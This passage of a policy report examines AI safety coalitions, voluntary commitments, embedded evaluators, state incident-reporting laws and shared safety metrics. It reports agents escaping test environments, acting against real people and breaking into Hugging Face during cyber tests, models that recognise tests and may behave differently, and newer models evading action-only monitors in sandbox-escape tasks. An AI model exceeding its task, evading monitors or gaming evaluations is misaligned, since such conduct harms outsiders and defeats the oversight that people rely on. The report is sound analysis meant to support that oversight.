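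An institute that finds a problem can tell the company, but the agreements don't let it stop a release. But according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An executive order that June also created a "voluntary framework" for access to top models up to 30 days before release. Companies may therefore find it unwise to refuse a test that the law doesn't require.

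### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include the American frontier developers, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. No other AI safety agreement among companies has signatories from so many countries.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, how the company would test for it, and which safeguards would keep a model below that level. If no safeguards could do that, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

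The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, all of them signatories. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published one ten months after the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that applied to unspecified future models. It then missed its own date for a final version, which it published in August 2025.

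The frameworks are harder to compare because each company chose its own thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both changes follow from the free-rider problem in industry self-regulation, where a company that keeps a burdensome promise alone may fall behind.

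After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The Seoul signatories promised this kind of behavior, but outsiders can't tell whether their frameworks caused the slowdowns.

The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, set up no body to decide whether a company has broken the commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises.

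An earlier pledge had a similarly mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to President Biden in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also score zero.

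### The White House Accord

President Trump obtained a newer pledge on September 29, 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

The accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

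The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord goes further than Seoul in requiring outside checks, but it doesn't define how much an auditor must see or what happens after a bad audit.

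### How the bodies score on the five conditions

This table scores each body on the five conditions of collective impact. A score of 0 means the condition is absent, 1 means it is partly in place, and 2 means it is largely in place. The scores are judgments based on how each body works.

| Body | Common agenda | Shared measurement | Mutually reinforcing activities | Continuous communication | Backbone support |
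|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2: members focus on a short list of severe risks | 0: members share warnings, not common indicators | 1: they pool threat information but fix their own models alone | 2: standing workstreams and a sharing agreement | 2: its own staff and director |
| Partnership on AI | 1: broad aims, with deep disagreements over some uses of AI | 0: members report no common figures | 1: partners write guidance together but need not follow it | 2: steering committees and regular partner meetings | 2: its own staff and chief executive |
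| Network of institutes | 1: agreement on testing, none on how to respond to results | 1: common tests in joint exercises, but no regular reporting | 2: institutes divide up the joint tests | 1: periodic meetings and exercises | 1: Britain coordinates alongside its own work |
| US consortium | 1: the government sets the agenda and has changed it | 0: members help write test guidance but report nothing | 1: members split into working groups | 1: contact runs through those groups | 1: government staff run it among other duties |
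| Seoul commitments | 1: one pledge, but each company sets its own thresholds | 0: companies need not measure risk in the same way | 0: each company acts alone | 0: the pledge set up no regular meetings | 0: nobody staffs it |
| White House Accord | 1: shared layers of control, loosely defined | 0: no common indicators | 0: each company builds its own controls | 1: signatories promised regular meetings | 0: no staff |

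The six bodies score lowest on shared measurement. Only the governments' network, which has no companies as members, scores above zero. The bodies with the most staff do better on communication, which staff can organize, than on measurement, which requires members to disclose information about themselves. A high score is not evidence that a body makes AI safer, since the Northwestern coalitions that most closely matched the model did worse than the others. The five conditions also leave out penalties for members that fall short, and none of the six bodies has a serious penalty.

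### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The idea of embedding outside evaluators in AI companies became prominent in September 2026. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same pledge.

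Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation. Both expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but acknowledges that money from a common pool or from government would be better. A pool would protect the evaluator in the same way that several funders protect a backbone organization.

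In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a deeper arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got desks, equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

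METR published its first reports on November 5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this speedup came from using AI to do the research. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

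A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much. So METR's access did not stop it from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic.

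Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. On December 4, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report, conceding that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). INPO's reports are secret too, but the nuclear regulator's inspectors can read them.

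Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, with exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This pilot also comes closest to comparing companies, because one evaluator studied four of them over the same month.

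Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

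The last objection is the strongest, because it applies however honest and skilled METR's staff are. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's criticism of the threshold suggests that its social ties have not silenced it, though this is only one disagreement. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

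### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Each examines one part of OpenAI's work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
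| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some lessons |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring later | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

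Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the conditions of its pilot assessment with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and records of earlier tests, but don't have "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves which staff may take part, sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, will get the full report and can hear complaints.

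Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

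Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House Accord, a weaker promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than oversight, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Both criticisms are fair. A short, limited first phase is a reasonable start, but it is best judged as a pilot until OpenAI widens access. Transluce expects a deeper assessment in early 2027.

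Assessors also need specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Apollo's approach partly addresses this, because a company that has to write down a claim will quickly find out whether it has evidence for it.

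### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on some of these checks. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

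The compact is still a proposal, with no signatories, budget or staff. No current AI safety body brings together the governments of the United States and China. The G20 includes both, but it cannot enforce what its members agree. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). That order could give other countries time to adopt similar rules, so that British companies don't bear the costs alone, but slow negotiations could delay rules that Britain could pass by itself.

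### What competition law lets rivals agree

Companies that coordinate on safety are also competitors, so competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what they may agree to. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

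Good intentions are a weak defense against antitrust claims. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is unsafe. An agreement among AI companies to delay a powerful model would raise the same problem, because subscribers could call it an agreement to withhold a better product.

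Rivals can still usually share warnings about attacks, fund joint research, and write common test methods, provided they don't use those methods to shut out a competitor. They can jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would slow all of them down, since the courts protect the right to lobby. Any company may also slow its own work for its own reasons, but it may not make this conditional on a rival's private promise to do the same.

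Safety cooperation can also hide collusion against safety. In 1969 the US government accused the big car makers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If AI companies agreed on a common level of safeguards, the agreement could also keep any of them from exceeding it.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that companies acting alike is not enough to show an agreement. Each chief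 executive can argue that he was giving his own opinion or asking for regulation. But a series of public promises, each of which depends on the others, could look more like an agreement.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about some of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access, and the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement, without a waiver. But Amodei is right about a joint slowdown, because each company would want assurance that its rivals were slowing too, and antitrust law restricts that assurance.

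Antitrust experts are divided over how to give companies more certainty. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a number of them for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There are good arguments for this position, because an exemption can outlast its purpose and protect ordinary collusion, while regulators can revise guidance as AI changes. Britain's competition authority published guidance in 2023 on what environmental agreements companies may make, and offered to look at their plans informally. American regulators can do something similar, since the Justice Department reviews proposed agreements on request and tells companies whether it would currently challenge them.

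Guidance would not block private antitrust suits in the United States, where plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. A reassuring letter from the Justice Department would make a government case unlikely, but it would not bind the courts or the subscribers who sued in September. Only Congress could fully protect a joint slowdown from such suits, by exempting it or ordering it.

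## What could AI safety coalitions measure in common?

The companies in today's AI safety bodies report no common indicator, so a coalition that wanted shared metrics would have to choose what to count. It would have three broad options, each with a different weakness.

| What to measure | Example | Who records it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and harms (outcomes) | Serious incidents in a year | Companies, which report to state governments | The worst events are too rare to show a trend |
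| Model behavior | Share of dangerous requests that a model refuses | AI safety institutes and benchmark makers | A model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
| Developer practices (process metrics) | Whether an outside auditor checks the company's safety framework | Outside graders, mostly from company documents | Good practices on paper may not make models safer |

### Incident reports required by law

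Three American states have passed laws that make AI companies report serious incidents. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

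The laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". An event qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

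A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
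|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
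| First yearly totals | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's approach. If a company discovers an incident on March 1, its New York report is due by March 4 and its California report by March 16. This gap affects how fast officials can respond but hardly matters for statistics.

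Pooling the data would be easy in some ways because all three states ask for an event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In California, companies file both kinds of report through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

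Each state will publish only anonymized totals, which can't simply be added together because the same incident may have to be reported to all three states. If each state reports four incidents in a year, the true number could be anywhere from four to 12. To remove the duplicates, officials would have to match individual reports, which are exempt from public records laws.

New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion. California and Illinois officials may send theirs to the federal government and to state agencies, but neither law mentions the agencies of other states. So a federal body is the most natural choice to combine the three states' reports. CAISI, which already tests companies' models, could do it.

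A federal reporting rule would be even simpler. All three laws let a company meet the state's reporting requirement by following a designated federal rule that is at least as strict, though New York would still want a copy of each report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois process covers federal rules on risk mitigation and audits as well as incidents.

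A pooled count might include very few incidents, though, because the definition is so narrow. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, late changes limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so many worrying events fall outside the definition. In August 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind and tightened its controls (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). None of the three laws would require a report of this unless someone was physically hurt or the agents deceived the model's developer.

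An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is harder to classify. Agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether the law covers the break-in depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke what they did. Companies will make that judgment first, and they have an interest in the answer. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, but only if officials find out about it.

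### What a year without a catastrophe proves

State totals could stay at zero for years. To see how little that would prove, suppose every developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance that n developer-years pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually take as an upper limit the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

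(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This shortcut, the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Ten developers working for five years make 50 developer-years, so a clean record over that time rules out only rates above

3 / 50 = 0.06, or about 6 percent a year.

If each of ten developers had a 6 percent annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year would be 46 percent (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Ruling out an annual risk above 1 percent per developer would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years for ten developers.

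A city tracking teenage births has a much easier task. If it has 10,000 girls aged 15 to 17 and 50 births per 1,000 girls, it records about 500 births a year. Chance alone moves that number by about 45 in either direction. If births fell to 400, the drop would be clear within a year, though nobody could yet say what caused it.

Halving each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent would be a huge success for an AI coalition. It would raise the chance that ten developers all go ten years without a catastrophe from 13 percent to 37 percent. A decade without a catastrophe, or a single catastrophe, would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the coalition had worked.

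The calculation also flatters the data, because it assumes the risk stays constant. A year in which no model could help design a virus says little about the risk from models that can. If only the most recent year is relevant, ten developers supply just ten developer-years, and a clean record rules out only rates above about 26 percent. (The rule of three gives 30 percent here, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

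Aviation faced a milder version of this problem and began looking for near misses in data from ordinary flights. An AI coalition could do the same by agreeing on a lower threshold for incidents than the state laws use. It could count every case in which an agent acted outside its permissions or a user got past a safeguard against weapons-related requests. These events seem common enough to show a trend.

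The number of near misses a company reports depends on how thoroughly it looks for them, though. Suppose one company monitors all its agents' work and finds 40 violations, while another of the same size monitors 5 percent and finds five. The second company looks eight times safer, but if its unmonitored work resembles the monitored work, it had about 100 violations. Members would have to report the share of activity they monitor along with the count.

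Even then the figures could be misleading. A company will find more violations if its monitors improve, and fewer if its models get better at evading them. Airlines also had decades of crash investigations from which to learn which near misses lead to disasters. AI companies have no such record, so a coalition would have to guess how much weight to give each type of violation.

### Getting the same result twice

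Tests avoid the problem of rare events because a tester can put thousands of questions to a model in a day. They are useful as a shared metric only if two testers get about the same result for the same model.

AI safety institutes have been working on common measures through their network's joint tests. In the second exercise, led by Singapore, they tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the answers.

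Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. The institutes concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture, and that human graders need clearer instructions. The next exercise covered agents' tendency to leak data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. It was mainly meant to find out how to test agents, and only secondarily to measure how the models performed.

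Two institutes can publish different rates of harmful answers for the same model output if they use different graders. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 are harmful. The first institute's grader catches 90 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags about 37 answers in total. The second institute's grader catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 3 percent, so it flags about 50. The first institute would publish a rate of 3.7 percent and the second a rate of 5 percent.

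Chance adds more variation. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 3 percent, two testers who each use 1,000 different prompts can get results 1.5 percentage points apart. With 12,000 prompts each, the gap would usually be under half a point.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, took a more centralized approach. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, uses 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 types of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and help with weapons. Automated graders judge each answer, and MLCommons compares the model's rate of harmful answers with that of a reference system:

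| Grade | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 percent |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

Using the same prompts and graders for every company largely removes differences in method. Keeping the prompts secret also guards against Goodhart's law by making it harder to train a model to pass the test. Broad grades hide small random differences, but only for models well inside a band. If the reference system gave harmful answers 2 percent of the time, a model with a true rate of 3 percent would be on the line between "good" and "fair" and could get either grade.

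A coalition could adopt such a benchmark quickly because companies would not have to share secrets. But AILuminate mainly measures how a chatbot responds to a harmful request. The risk that a capable agent will deceive its developer is separate, and tests for it have a deeper problem.

### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. The AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its developer's intentions (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

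Considering the possibility does not mean that the model behaved differently because of it. A person who suspects that a shopper is a mystery customer may serve them just as usual. But testers cannot assume this, and the numbers show what is at stake. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, testers will measure

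0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.8 percent.

If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real tasks, its actual rate of misbehavior will be

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.1 percent.

This problem is worse for shared metrics than for a company's own tests, because a coalition compares companies. Suppose a rival's model has the same tendencies but suspects a test only 40 percent of the time. Testers would measure 12.4 percent for the rival, about seven times the first company's result. The company whose model is better at recognizing tests would rank better in the coalition's table, even if the rival's model behaves identically in real use.

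Testers could look only at the cases in which the model did not seem to suspect a test, but few would be left. If the model seemed suspicious in 96 percent of 500 cases, 20 would remain. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as 15 percent by the rule of three. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 20 cases without writing it down. The AI Security Institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to do so.

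Coalition members could reduce the problem by publishing, with every score, how often the model suspected it was being tested, so that readers know how far to trust the score. They could build tests from real tasks, which a model may find harder to tell apart from ordinary work. They could also examine records of how models behaved in internal use, as some embedded assessors have begun to do. These records are the best of the three sources, but companies guard them closely, and a shared metric would require every member to open them on similar terms.

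The AI Security Institute also studies monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch a particular AI system misbehaving. Monitors are often other AI models that read an agent's actions and its written reasoning. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, newer models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. Monitorability would make a useful shared metric because it affects whether a company would notice an incident. But it is also measured through tests, so it can have the same problem.

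### Grading what developers do

Developer practices are easier to observe than a model's intentions. The most prominent attempt to compare these practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The nonprofit grades nine companies twice a year. The index's stated aim is to offset the profit motive by making safety practices comparable, so that companies face reputational pressure (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

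Staff collected evidence for the grades up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area. They applied absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The final scores are averages of the letter grades, converted to numbers from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

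| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
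| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more advanced AI, is the weakest area. Reviewers also criticized safety frameworks that lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release, but they credited Anthropic for its relatively detailed framework and OpenAI for using a wide range of outside testers.

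The letter grades look more precise than they are. The overall grades appear to round scores down, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7. If all seven experts graded every area and the areas counted equally, one expert grading Anthropic one step higher in every area would have raised it to a B-. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the index shows it as having dropped from a C+ in the previous edition. That edition lacked two of the current indicators, on companies' handling of major incidents and on military use of their AI, so some grade changes may reflect these additions.

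Readers can't check how much the experts agreed, because the individual grades are confidential. Confidentiality protects reviewers who might otherwise hesitate to criticize a powerful company. But publishing the spread of grades without names would protect them equally well and show whether a difference between two companies' grades is meaningful.

The trade publication eWeek cautioned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, since they combine technical testing with governance and transparency. Every scorecard based on disclosure, including the one that scored companies on their White House promises, favors companies that write good documents over those that test carefully but publish little.

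Another weakness is that the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, also campaigns on the subject. One indicator covers whether a company's leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another covers whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can reasonably reject the ban and still have strong safeguards. The two indicators are among ten in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would make up about 3 percent of the overall grade. Dropping them would change the index little and make it harder for companies to dismiss.

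A company can't veto a bad grade from the index, which is a clear advantage over anything the companies have set up for themselves. A coalition could keep that advantage by agreeing on what its members disclose and leaving the grading to outsiders.

### Should a coalition track practices anyway?

Of the candidate measures, a coalition could measure only practices well within a year. A company can hire an auditor or publish a framework in months, whereas catastrophe rates may not become measurable for decades. Members also control their own practices, so they can learn from a poor result what to change. Many community coalitions tracked only outcomes that were slow to change and could not tell which of their activities worked.

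State laws already require some common reporting that a coalition could build on. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois goes further by requiring companies to publish risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let a coalition collect them automatically.

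From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't tie payment to the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the law after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

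Audit results would be a simple shared metric, but a weak one. The auditor checks whether a company followed the law's requirements and the framework it wrote for itself, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Outside certification in the chemical industry is a warning, since researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

Several AI companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the index that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A coalition that counted published frameworks would have recorded progress while the promises inside them got weaker.

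No one can yet show that better safety practices lead to fewer incidents. The opioid coalitions handed out far more naloxone without a clear fall in overdose deaths, even though naloxone has a proven effect on the person who receives it. Safety frameworks don't have that kind of proof. There are also too few companies to settle the question soon. With nine, the correlation between grades and incident rates would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

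A common standard can also stop companies from improving. If every member reports testing models for two weeks before release, two weeks becomes the norm, even if the next generation of models needs two months. Companies that meet the standard can then point to it when a regulator or a customer asks for more.

These objections are strongest against metrics that record whether a document exists. They are weaker against practices that limit damage through a mechanism people can trace, such as:

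- how many days a member takes to fix a jailbreak that another member reported
- what share of internal agent activity a monitor checks, and how often it catches violations that testers plant
- what share of major models an outside tester examined before internal use, and whether the tester could publish the result

Companies could still game each of these measures. For example, a company could mark a jailbreak as fixed after blocking only one wording of it, so the member that reported the flaw should confirm the fix. But a company that improves on these measures has probably become somewhat harder to attack or better at noticing its own models' misbehavior, which a count of published frameworks can't show.

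## Which findings transfer to AI safety?

Good metrics are of little use if the companies that supply the data have reasons to hide their findings. Most of the evidence on coalitions comes from American towns and schools, or from industries with a single national regulator. How much of it applies to AI depends on five differences between those settings and AI.

AI companies can prevent the harm, but they can also cause it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies compete, so one that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind. The worst outcome has never happened, so a coalition can't measure progress by how often it occurs. The technology changes within months. The actors are also spread across many countries. American and Chinese developers answer to different governments, and once a company releases a model's weights, people in any country can run the model.

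| Finding | Verdict for AI | Difference that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Following the collective impact model did not predict success | Transfers | Companies compete, and the model has no answer to a member that cheats |
| Gains took at least three years | Fails | The technology changes within months |
| Coalitions did better when they could choose from tested programs | Transfers with changes | Nobody can test a measure against an event that has never happened |
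| Backbones matter but depend on their funders | Transfers | The likely funders are the companies that create the risk |
| Inclusion changes who benefits more clearly than whether outcomes improve | Transfers with changes | Outsiders see incidents that companies miss |
| Industry coalitions need sanctions or a regulator behind them | Transfers with changes | No regulator covers every developer |

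### The model and the timetable

One AI coalition already uses the collective impact name. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that assesses large companies on social issues, convened the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI in 2022. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) counts 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion and 14 civil society groups among the coalition's members. The coalition has a common goal, quarterly meetings, a staff and a shared set of data on 200 technology companies, which it targets but does not include as members.

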